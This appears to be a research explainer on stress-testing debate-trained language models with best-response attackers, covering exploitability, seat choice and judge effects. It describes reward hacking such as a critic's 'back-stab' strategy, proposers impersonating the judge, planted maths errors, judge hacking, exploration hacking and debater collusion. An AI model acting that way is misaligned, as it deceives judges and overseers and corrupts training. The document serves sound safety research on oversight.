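# Designing best-response attacks against frozen language-model debaters

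## What does a best-response attack on a frozen debater measure?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two models argue before a weaker judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that lying loses debates, so that models trained this way learn to tell the truth. A best-response attack tests a model trained this way. The tester freezes the model's weights and prompts, then trains or searches for an opponent optimized only to beat it before the same judge. Researchers have run tests of this kind on programs that play Go, chess, poker and Diplomacy. Nobody seems to have published a complete one on a debate-trained language model, so most of the evidence on how the measurement behaves comes from games.

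### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, and the two answers may agree. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the two scores always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum.

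The running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Good debaters go straight to the point that decides the answer, so the judge never sees a full list of either place's merits.

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Their theoretical support also concerns optimal play. A polynomial-time judge can check answers only to problems in NP when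 given one debater's evidence, but with two optimal debaters it can decide any problem in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class.

Real training never reaches optimal play. Irving and colleagues propose self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did in Go and chess. They concede that approximately optimal play is what matters in practice, and they call their hope that such play will still be honest "far from a solid argument".

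### Why a steady win rate shows so little

The win rate during self-play, the obvious metric to watch, doesn't show how much a debater could still improve. If one model plays both sides and swaps seats at random, it wins half its debates against itself throughout training, whatever its skill. If the seats are fixed, with a proposer who puts forward an answer and a critic who argues against it, the proposer's win rate can change. Once it levels off, neither side is still finding improvements, though there may be many left to find.

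Suppose that a false claim has a short, convincing refutation that the critic never produced in training. The critic was never rewarded for that refutation, so training did not push it towards making it, and the proposer was not penalized for the claim. Since the two debaters share weights, or at least a training history, if one missed the refutation, the other probably did too. The win rate then stays flat while the proposer's false claim goes unrefuted.

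Irving and colleagues describe another way this can happen in self-play. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out lies. Once neither of them lies, they get no practice at pointing out lies and forget how, so a debater that goes back to lying wins for a while. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should settle stably on optimal play. A model frozen after it has forgotten how to point out lies, but before lying returns, would look honest against itself and have no defence against a liar.

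A plateau in debate training is hard to interpret. For example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model's judgments supply the reward. Accuracy collapsed under ordinary RLAIF but held up under debate, although it levelled off below what training on verified answers achieves. The paper does not establish why. The debaters may have reached equilibrium in a game that this judge makes imperfect, or they may have stopped short of equilibrium, and the training curve could look the same in both cases.

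The clearest demonstration that self-play can stop short of an unexploitable strategy comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze the network of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and trained an adversary on games against it. The adversary used less than 14% of the compute that went into training KataGo, yet won more than 97% of games against a version that searches deeply enough to be superhuman. It plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, but it defeats KataGo by luring it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently had not reached one.

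Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier attack in *Approximate Exploitability* that suggests a possible mechanism. Their attacker beat a replica of AlphaZero at Go by steering it into end positions that the network confidently misjudged as wins. Their best guess was that the network had seen such positions only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten that they were losses. Irving and colleagues feared similar forgetting in debate. Unlike Go, which has fixed rules, debate relies on a fallible judge, so a debater can also win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors (judge hacking).

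### Best response, exploitability and NashConv

Fix a judge J and a set of questions. Put the frozen debater d in one seat and an attacker a in the other. Write u(a, d; J) for the attacker's expected score, averaged over the questions, the random sampling of both models and any randomness in the verdict. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, this is simply the attacker's chance of winning. The best response is the attacker that makes it as large as possible:

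a\* = the a that maximises u(a, d; J), with d and J held fixed

Timbers and colleagues point out that holding d fixed turns a two-player game into a problem for a single learner. The frozen debater and the judge become part of the environment, so standard reinforcement learning applies.

How good a\* looks depends on what one compares it with. Let v be the value of the game to the attacker's seat, that is, the score it earns when both sides play optimally. The exploitability of the frozen debater is then

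u(a\*, d; J) − v

which is the extra that a best response takes from d beyond what an optimal player in d's seat would concede. It is zero for an optimal debater and never negative. A trained model can usually play either seat, so a tester can run one attack on it as proposer and another on it as critic. The sum of the two exploitabilities is called NashConv. (Usage varies. Timbers and colleagues, and also *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper on a widely used software library for game research, reserve "exploitability" for NashConv divided by the number of players.)

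Nobody knows v for a real debate. Computing it would mean solving a game whose moves are paragraphs of English. Nor is one half a safe guess, since speaking first or last may carry an advantage. The practical substitute is the score of the ordinary self-play opponent s, in the same seat and before the same judge:

gain(a) = u(a, d; J) − u(s, d; J)

When a is the best response, *OpenSpiel* defines this quantity as a player's incentive to deviate. If s and d are in equilibrium, no attacker has a positive gain. The invented figures below show how these quantities are related.

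| Attacker's seat | Self-play opponent wins | Best response wins | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 48% | 55% | 7 points |
| Critic | 52% | 70% | 18 points |
| Sum | 100% | 125% | 25 points |

The total of 25 points is NashConv, which can be computed without knowing v. The values of the two seats add up to 100%, as do the two self-play scores, so the total is the same whichever pair is used as the baseline.

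The split between the seats is less trustworthy. The 18-point gain in the second row can overstate the frozen proposer's weakness. If optimal play would give the critic's seat 60%, only 10 of those points come from the proposer's weakness. The other 8 arise because the self-play critic was winning less than it should have. A gain in one seat therefore shows that the self-play pair was out of equilibrium, but not which debater was responsible. With good attackers in both seats, a tester can tell how far the model as a whole is from equilibrium.

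Theory provides a baseline for some debate protocols. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a prover breaks an argument into subclaims and an estimator assigns them probabilities. The theorems imply that the prover's expected payoff drops below a known threshold when it cannot build its case from well-supported subclaims that the models can answer, so the payoff can be used to tell whether training has succeeded. This assumes that training converges to the right kind of equilibrium. The prover's payoff would presumably also be high if the estimator had missed a flaw, and attacking the prover with a better estimator could check for this.

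### Why the attack gives only a lower bound

Any attacker that a tester actually finds is one of the candidates over which the best response is the maximum. Its score cannot exceed the maximum, so its gain cannot exceed the best-response gain. If it gains 18 points, at least 18 were there to be had. If it gains nothing, the tester has learned that the best-response gain is at least zero, which was already certain, because the self-play opponent is itself a candidate. (The bound applies to expected scores. A tester who tries many attackers and reports the luckiest one on the debates that selected it will overstate the gain, and should score the chosen attacker on fresh debates.)

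In small games, the bound can be measured against the true value, and it can be far too low. Timbers and colleagues ran their learned attacker against simple strategies in a reduced form of two-player no-limit poker, where they could calculate the exact answer. Against a player that always calls, the exact NashConv is 2.33 big blinds per game. The learned attacker found 1.61, or 69% of it, while an older search method with hand-written poker knowledge found 2.31. Against a player that acts at random, the learned attacker did better, finding 8.71 out of 8.80 while the older method found only 5.69. The shortfall seems to depend on how well the attack method suits the flaw, which a tester in a large game does not know beforehand.

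In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that learned to beat their AlphaZero replica as it stood after 50,000 training batches, but not after 100,000 or more. They thought the attacker failed because it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from, not because the replica had become sound. The replica was not especially strong either, since without search its network could not beat the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish.

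After the ring attack became public, KataGo's training began to include positions from it, and the new networks defended well against the original adversary. A tester who reran the old attack would have measured a small gain and might have concluded that the weakness was fixed. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that one newly trained adversary beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games at a moderate search setting, using a different trick in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones.

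Other groups also report their figures as lower bounds. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, using a separate attacker for each position at the table. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) does too, but its attacker was trained against a copy of the agent. Training against the full search-based agent would have taken too much compute, so the researchers attacked a network that imitated it and needed less. They judged the original to be almost certainly less exploitable than the copy. A gain against a copy is a lower bound only for the copy until someone replays the attack against the original. Debate researchers may well face the same problem if they attack a debater using a shortened prompt or a judge that needs less compute, because the attack would then have to be replayed under the original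 conditions.

A failed attack is still worth something when the search behind it was serious, but it never becomes a proof.

### Winning more is not the same as lying more

A rising win rate says nothing about who was telling the truth. The test needs a second number, the rate of successful lies: the share of debates in which the attacker gets the judge to accept a verdict that ground truth marks as wrong. Ground truth here means an independent record such as an answer key, a unit test or a formal proof check. Every win falls on one side or the other, so

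win rate = rate of wins with a correct verdict + rate of successful lies

and an attacker can raise the total through either term. Imagine a frozen proposer that gives false answers to 20 questions in 100, none of which the self-play critic has ever caught. An attacker in the critic's seat that learns to catch them all gains 20 points and never tells a lie. The model was clearly out of equilibrium. For the debate hypothesis, though, this is fairly good news, because the lies turned out to be refutable and more training might have exposed them.

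The lie rate can also rise while the gain stays at zero. An attacker might win as often as the self-play opponent did, but lose some debates it used to win honestly and win others by deceit. The gain alone would miss this change. Detecting it requires comparing the attacker's lie rate with the self-play opponent's.

Irving and colleagues measured something like a lie rate in their one machine experiment. The judge was a small image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, and a tree search with full access to the judge chose the moves for both. With randomly chosen pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. With debate, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, so a liar playing near-optimally succeeded on about one image in nine. The successful lies were concentrated in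 particular confusions, such as passing off a 5 as an 8.

In that experiment the defender searched as hard as the liar, so the one image in nine is an estimate of how often a lie survives a nearly perfect defence before this judge. A frozen debater defends with whatever it learned in training, so an attack on it finds both those lies and lies that a better defender would have refuted. Separating the two takes more work, and some of the lies that would survive even a nearly perfect defence may be judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that debaters trained against a weaker language-model judge learned to hack it, and calls preventing this an open challenge.

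### What the result bears on

The most developed argument that depends on such a measurement is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe in a stated setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents this case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument rests on four claims: training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game; in such equilibria the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases; the error rate stays low during deployment; and the deployment can tolerate that many errors. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the same programme, Pfau (2025) says that theory should support the second claim by showing that the protocol is honest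 at equilibrium, and that separate empirical evidence should support the first by showing that training reached equilibrium.

A best-response attack tests the first claim almost exactly as stated. Buhl and colleagues define the equilibrium over whole policies, not over the moves of a single debate, and say it holds when neither debater can improve its expected payoff by switching to a different policy. An attacker with a large gain in expected payoff therefore refutes the claim. How large the gain must be depends on how approximate the equilibrium can be before the second claim fails.

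The usual signs of convergence are weaker evidence. Buhl and colleagues accept diminishing returns from training, together with outputs that look reasonable, as evidence of a local equilibrium. They see the most danger in the step from a local to a global equilibrium, where they worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn high reward so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a debater might withhold good counterarguments that it does not want humans to know about. They want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward. One of six early ideas for obtaining them is very close to the test described here. It continues training Bob by adversarial reinforcement learning while holding Alice's policy constant. If Alice's reward does not fall much, that is evidence that she was not exploration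 hacking.

They do not know how to get robust guarantees, they strongly expect to need new methods that look inside the model, and they call the lack a "major gap". Buhl, posting as marie db in a forum discussion of the sketch, applied the same reasoning to debaters who collude by not pointing out each other's flaws. She argued that a debater who stays silent about a flaw gives up reward, so finding no significant gains from further exploration would be "some evidence against this kind of collusion". She added that nobody yet knew whether any of the ideas would work. UK AISI's forum version of the sketch still lists whether training reliably reaches equilibrium as a question for experiments.

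Particular caution is needed if Bob starts from the same weights as Alice, because he may also be holding back and may continue to do so under further training. Alice's reward would then stay high even if a Bob who tried could lower it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that models can resist training in this way, at least when they have been trained to do so. They fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively, and the models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to draw out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks, while performing normally on related tasks.

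The attack is a much weaker test of the second claim, that equilibria contain few errors, because that claim covers only debaters at equilibrium. A gain shows that the self-play pair was not at equilibrium, but not whether the attacker and the frozen debater are. If the debater could have refuted the attacker's lies but never learned how, those lies are not counterexamples. A lie would begin to count against the claim if it still worked after the debater had trained against it. This might happen with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side can locate.

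A low gain does not establish the second claim either. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a small matrix game in which the returns in an approximate equilibrium differ greatly from those in an exact one. In a constant-sum game, however, the score is within ε of the game's value if neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. But this bounds only win rates. Suppose the judge is almost indifferent between the true answer and a false one on a third of the questions. A debater that gives the false answer to all of these would gain almost nothing by switching to the truth, so it can be wrong on a third of the questions and still be very nearly unexploitable.

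## Which seat should the attacker take?

A debater can deceive a judge into accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, and in most debate formats the attacker's seat determines which of these it can win by doing. If developers will deploy only the proposer's answers, the attacker should start in the proposer's seat, because training suffers most when the judge accepts wrong answers. It should then try the critic's seat, where it will probably win more often, though many of those wins may be due more to the judge and the order of turns than to the frozen debater.

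### What a lie looks like from each seat

| Attacker's seat | Frozen debater's task | Successful lie | Error exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Find the flaw and explain it to the judge | The judge accepts a wrong answer | False acceptance |
| Critic | Give an answer that withstands criticism | The judge rejects a right answer over an invented or irrelevant flaw | Wrongful rejection |
| Rebutter | Make a criticism that survives the reply | The judge dismisses a sound criticism and accepts a wrong answer | False acceptance |
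| Either side of a two-answer debate | Defend the right answer against a wrong one | The judge prefers the attacker's wrong answer | Both at once |

An attacking proposer needs a false answer whose flaw the frozen critic will miss or fail to explain. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a prompt for generating such an answer. The model first solves a maths problem correctly in hidden reasoning, then plants one small error, such as a wrong sign, that changes the final answer. It keeps every other step rigorous to avoid drawing attention to the mistake.

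In that study, an attacking critic has to discredit a correct answer, because it receives one minus the proposer's reward and so can never gain by endorsing a wrong one. Other protocols allow this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree or disagree with the proposal, and both debaters can win. An attacking critic could then lie by endorsing a wrong answer, and the tester should count that as a false acceptance.

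The rebutter is usually the proposer speaking again after the critic. A tester can give the attacker both turns or only the rebuttal. Giving it only the rebuttal holds a wrong proposal and a sound criticism fixed, so any change in the verdict must come from the reply. The evidence on how much a reply helps a liar is mixed. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* sampled many proposals and favoured those the judge scored highest. On formal proofs in the language Lean, adding a rebuttal round raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On programming problems and ARC-AGI grid puzzles, the extra round raised accuracy. The prompts forbade the rebutter to concede, so it had to defend wrong proofs as firmly as right ones. The main experiments covered only 28 questions. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to their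 judges.

In a symmetric debate, each side defends its own answer, so a wrong verdict both accepts a false answer and rejects a true one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses symmetric debates about short stories that the judge sees only through the debaters' quotations. An attacker there might lie by quoting a real sentence from the story and leaving out the one that changes its meaning.

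When the tester assigns the answers, only the debates in which the attacker holds the wrong one can produce a lie. Pooling them with the other debates would make the attacker look better than it is. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that models often concede when they have to argue for the incorrect answer, so an attacker with the correct answer may win almost by default. If both sides choose their own answers instead, they may choose the same one and leave the judge with nothing to decide.

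### Why accepting a wrong answer usually matters more

When the judge accepts a wrong answer, training rewards the proposer for it and makes similar answers more likely. When the judge rejects a right answer, the proposer only misses a reward it deserved. Elasky and colleagues draw this distinction and find that critics help mainly with the first error, which is the more harmful one. In three of their five pairings of debater and judge, adding a critic cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, compared with letting the proposer argue alone. The rate at which they rejected right answers stayed roughly the same. Those critics were prompted but not trained to win, so the result is weak evidence about how critics would behave under pressure to win.

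The difference matters most when nobody will use the critic's output. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, describes a plan to deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic's purpose is to make the training reward accurate, and the paper accepts that the critic may lie in the process. It compares the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

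An attack from the proposer's seat therefore tests the model as a critic, a role it will not have after deployment. The frozen critic's blind spots still matter because they show where a proposer in training could have earned reward for a false answer. They do not show that the frozen proposer gives such answers. A tester can measure how often it does by scoring its answers against the answer key, without an attacker.

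Wrongful rejection matters more if developers keep the debate running after training. The same team suggests sometimes running the full debate at test time to catch undesirable behaviour. A lying critic could then block sound work, or raise so many false alarms that people start to ignore it. Wrongful rejection can also matter during training if a critic's attacks become so effective that right answers receive no more reward than wrong ones.

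*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats the two errors separately in its theory. Soundness means that an honest estimator, the counterpart of the critic, wins on average against a dishonest prover. Completeness means that an honest prover with a suitable argument wins against any dishonest estimator. The argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims do not overturn its conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so it rejects some right answers to avoid accepting wrong ones.

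The theory also limits what an attack on a frozen estimator can refute. It assumes that the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds, and the soundness proof constructs the estimator only after fixing the prover. A frozen estimator cannot respond to a new prover. If it loses to one, the theorem still holds, but the estimator has evidently not learned a defence that carries over to provers outside its training.

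### A critic that learned to win with bad criticism

An experiment by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026), which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses as concurrent work, shows what an attacker in the critic's seat is likely to find. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight language model, to play both seats on the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged some runs, and a fixed copy of the Qwen model judged others. The critic speaks last in both protocols they used. In the two-turn protocol, the proposer gives a solution and the critic responds. The four-turn protocol adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final statement from the critic.

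The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate protocols did better than training a proposer that argues alone, and worse than training directly on the answer key. With the Qwen judge, which classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, the protocols' results were too close to tell apart.

The judges' verdicts got worse in the four-turn runs. With the Llama judge, the share of verdicts that matched the answer key fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

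The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to win by condemning every proposal in harsh, emotive language, for example by repeating that a solution was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the four-turn runs, it also learned to agree at first that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it wrong in the final turn, after the proposer had used its only rebuttal. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab" strategy.

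They blame two features of the game. The critic always gains when the judge rejects the proposal, and nothing rewards it for honesty. It also has a last-mover advantage, since no one can answer its final statement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides some independent support for the point about incentives. Some of its critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and others to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, both kinds attacked and nitpicked whatever the proposer wrote.

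It may seem odd that the proposer kept improving while the judge rejected more of its correct work. Wells and colleagues suggest that it still had an incentive to give the best proposal it could, even if rejection was likely. A simplified model shows why this is plausible. The proposer's incentive to be right is roughly

P(judge accepts | answer is right) − P(judge accepts | answer is wrong)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. A harsh critic then lowers these rates to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but being right still adds 30 points to the chance of acceptance. Wells and colleagues' training method scores each proposal relative to others on the same question, so a critic that lowers the rewards of all those proposals equally leaves their scores unchanged. The incentive to answer correctly disappears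 only when the critic makes the judge reject right and wrong answers equally often.

Wells and colleagues suggest two repairs. The first is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can identify a criticism as spurious. But someone must decide whether the proposer is right, and a judge that fell for the criticism may not be able to. The second is to have both debaters make their final statements simultaneously. This would stop the critic from saving its attack for a moment when only it can speak, but would leave its one-sided incentive in place. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that patches like these might only lead to subtler failures.

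The plotted runs used a single random seed, and the researchers had tuned the debate prompts more than those for the proposer-only baseline. The runs also did not test a best-response attack, because the proposer was learning too. A critic trained against a frozen proposer should have an easier time, since its target cannot adapt. It will therefore probably find late, spurious attacks early in its search, so a high win rate would not be evidence that the frozen proposer is especially weak.

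### Word limits and the critic's advantage

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an even more lopsided game. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic began writing much longer responses and soon won on almost all prompts, because the judge favoured longer text. The team also reports that accuracy collapsed in these runs. In the simplified model above, accuracy would collapse if right answers stopped earning more than wrong ones, but the researchers did not establish the mechanism.

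They restored the balance by limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words. They put the limit in the prompt and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to the proposer's original solution or to either player's hidden reasoning. Training went similarly under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

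The word limit also made critiques less clear. A critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error it has found, and the judge may then accept a wrong answer that a longer critique would have exposed. Word limits can therefore reduce wrongful rejections but cause false acceptances. An attacking proposer could exploit this by choosing errors that take many words to explain. If it succeeds, the tester should check whether the frozen critic missed the flaw or ran out of words, for instance by replaying the debate with a longer limit and labelling the result as a different game.

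The researchers also attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play. The critic sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer must write a solution that will hold up against any attack. They consider this partly desirable because it forces the proposer to be very convincing. For a tester, this means a critic's win rate is high to begin with.

### Making the comparison fair

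The main attack should keep the turn order and length limits under which the frozen debater trained. An attacking critic with unlimited space could win through length alone, and the tester would learn mostly about the judge. Adding a rebuttal turn for a proposer that was not trained to give rebuttals would be equally misleading. If training penalised extra length instead of cutting it off, the attacker should face the same penalty. The attacker may still exceed the limit despite the penalty, so the tester should report wins from over-length attacks separately.

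When the seats are this uneven, a tester should compare attackers by their gain over the ordinary opponent in the same seat, not by their win rates. If the ordinary critic wins 70% of debates and the ordinary proposer 30%, an attacking critic that wins 75% has gained 5 points, while an attacking proposer that wins 45% has gained 15.

Testers have to measure these baselines, because one side may have an advantage before any attack begins. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the verdicts of 369 people who each judged an AI debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, either the right or the wrong side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, which moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. An ordinary opponent that picked up such habits in training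 may therefore already score highly. Speaking order may also give one side an advantage, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model judges favoured the second speaker.

*When Order Matters* (2026) compares debates run in both orders, with the same models, questions and protocol, to isolate the effect of order. Swapping the speeches in a finished transcript would not do this, since each speech responds to those before it. A tester can run the same comparison for a symmetric debate, but it makes little sense with a proposer and a critic, because the critic has nothing to criticize until the proposer has spoken.

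Training checkpoints are a convenient source of ordinary opponents. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* paired proposers with critics from slightly earlier and later in the same run, and found that win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training. These opponents show how much the ordinary score varies, but they cannot replace an attacker because they probably share many of the frozen debater's blind spots.

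If the same weights play both seats, the tester should attack both. In that study, the researchers split each training batch roughly evenly between the proposer and the critic, and they warn that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning. A model could therefore become a strong proposer but remain a poor critic, and an attack on its proposals alone would miss the weakness that lets false answers through.

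## Should the judge be held fixed, or attacked too?

For the main attack, a tester should freeze the judge that rewarded the debater in training and accept that the attacker will exploit it. The attacker is rewarded based on the judge's verdict, so it learns whatever sways the judge, and a win may have little to do with the debater. The tester can also run the attack without the frozen debater, and can show the finished debates to a judge that never rewarded the attacker. These controls help separate weaknesses in the judge from weaknesses in the debater, but neither does so completely.

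### A best response to two things at once

The attacker can raise its expected score u(a, d; J) by exploiting either the debater d or the judge J. It can defend a false claim whose flaw d never learned to spot, or write in a style that J trusts too much, in which case it may win even if d explains the flaw perfectly. Both outcomes count as successful lies when compared with ground truth.

Whether an attacker gains by hacking the judge or by making an argument the debater fails to refute hardly matters for the claim that training reached equilibrium. The judge is part of the game, so either way the attacker has found a profitable strategy that self-play left unused. But developers need to know which it was when they decide what to repair. More debate training may teach the debater the refutation it lacked, but if the judge is easy to hack, it may teach both sides to hack.

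There is also a good argument for treating debater and judge as one target, because training rewards depend on both. If a proposer can get a false answer past both the critic and the judge, training reinforces that answer, whichever of them was at fault. If developers later use debates to check a deployed model's work, a lie that gets through does the same harm either way. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) proposed a similar evaluation, which would assume that the models are already scheming and test whether debate still works as an oversight method.

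On this view, the lie rate against the pair is the main result, and dividing the blame within the pair helps whoever has to fix it. That seems right as long as developers keep the same judge. If they plan to replace it with a newer model, they also need to know which lies depend on the old judge.

### What each kind of judge can identify

| Judge | What a successful lie shows | What stays uncertain |
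|---|---|---|
| The training judge, frozen | The pair that supplied the training reward accepts a falsehood | Whether the debater or the judge is at fault |
| A second judge, never used for reward | The lie does not depend on one judge's peculiarities | Whether the two judges share a blind spot |
| A judge with the answer key | Nothing, since no lie succeeds; the key can show whether the debater named the real flaw | Whether the training judge would have believed a better reply |
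| Human judges | The lie misleads people | Whether an attack optimized on people would do much better |
| A judge retrained during the attack | The lie survives an attempt to correct the judge | How the debater would do before any one fixed judge |

An attack tests the debater on the game it was trained to play only if the judge is the frozen training judge. An attacker rewarded by a different judge could win because the debater never learned what persuades that judge. Freezing the judge also gives the attacker a stable target and lets another team repeat the attack. Other judges are most useful for re-evaluating debates the attack has already produced.

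### An invented example

Suppose a tester makes an attacker the proposer and has it defend a false answer to every question. The figures in this example are invented.

| Condition | Successful lies |
|---|---|
| The training judge reads the attacker's case with no opponent | 40% |
| The training judge reads the attacker's debate with the frozen debater | 15% |
| An unseen judge reads those same debates | 6% |

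Some of the 40% may not be due to the attacker's arguments, because the judge might have accepted a plausible false answer without any argument. Radhakrishnan's experiments included a baseline for this, a "blind" judge that saw a question and two possible answers but no arguments. It was right about 67% of the time, so it picked the wrong answer on about a third of the questions.

If the attacker, the questions and the false answers are the same in both conditions, the fall from 40% to 15% is the effect of the frozen debater's turns. But those turns may not contain good refutations, since a judge may become warier whenever anyone objects. A stock objection, such as "the solution contains an error", might have cut the rate to 25% by itself. The tester can check this by replacing the debater's turns with that objection. The tester should also run honest proposals through the same debates. If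 the debater lowers acceptance of right answers as much as wrong ones, it has made the judge stricter without making it more accurate.

The 25 points are also a net figure. The debater might have stopped 28 lies in every 100 and helped 3 succeed that would have failed without it, perhaps by conceding a point that the judge had doubted. Comparing the two verdicts on each question would show this.

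"The same attack" could mean reusing the attacker trained against the debater or training a new one against the judge alone. The first attacker learned partly to beat the debater, so a new one might reach 60% where it reached 40%. Reusing the attacker shows what the debater's turns do, while training a new one shows how far the judge can be hacked. If the attacker is the critic, removing the proposer leaves it nothing to criticize, so the control needs a correct solution from another source, with nobody to defend it.

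Some of the lies in the remaining 15% might have succeeded against any reply, so the tester can attribute a lie to the debater only after finding a reply that reverses the same judge's verdict. If a search finds such replies for a third of these lies, debater weakness accounts for at least 5 of the 15 points, and the cause of the other 10 remains unknown.

The drop from 15% to 6% must come from the change of judge, since the debates are identical. But the 9-point difference doesn't necessarily measure judge hacking, because the unseen judge may know more mathematics or may reject more claims of every kind. Luck can also contribute if the tester selected the attacker on these same debates, so the training judge should reread them too. The debater may still be partly at fault, because a better reply might have kept the training judge from accepting those lies.

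The 6% is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve before the unseen judge, because nobody optimized an attack against that judge. An attack that was optimized this way might reach 15% or more. The unseen judge should also read the attacker's cases with no opponent. If it accepts 6% of those as well, the debater's turns made no net difference to its error rate, and the low figure is due to the judge.

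### How much an opponent protects a fixed judge

The main experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes close to a no-opponent control. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

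In the baseline, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge read it without hearing from an opponent. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who replied before the judge decided. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each exchange, and the proposer's reward was the share in its favour. The team didn't use the answer key to set rewards in either version, but did use it to measure how often the judge was right.

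For this they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts right answers that the judge accepted and TN wrong answers that it rejected. FP counts wrong answers that it accepted and FN right answers that it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge whose verdicts carry no information scores 0. Accuracy can mislead, since a judge that accepts every solution is 75% accurate if 75% of the solutions are right. The team defines reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient over training. A tester whose attacker always lies cannot compute the coefficient from the attacker's debates alone, because the calculation also requires some right answers.

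With no opponent, the coefficient fell steadily while the proposer's reward kept rising. The proposer had learned to write with unearned authority, skip steps, and add commentary written as if by the judge or the critic. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems differed little: 72.6% for the lone proposer, 74.7% for debate, and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly from the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The lone-proposer figure pools three random seeds, the debate figure pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate had a higher peak than the lone proposer, but acknowledges that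 this is overconfident because the analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Under debate, accuracy also held up after the peak, which is the more useful result because developers without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

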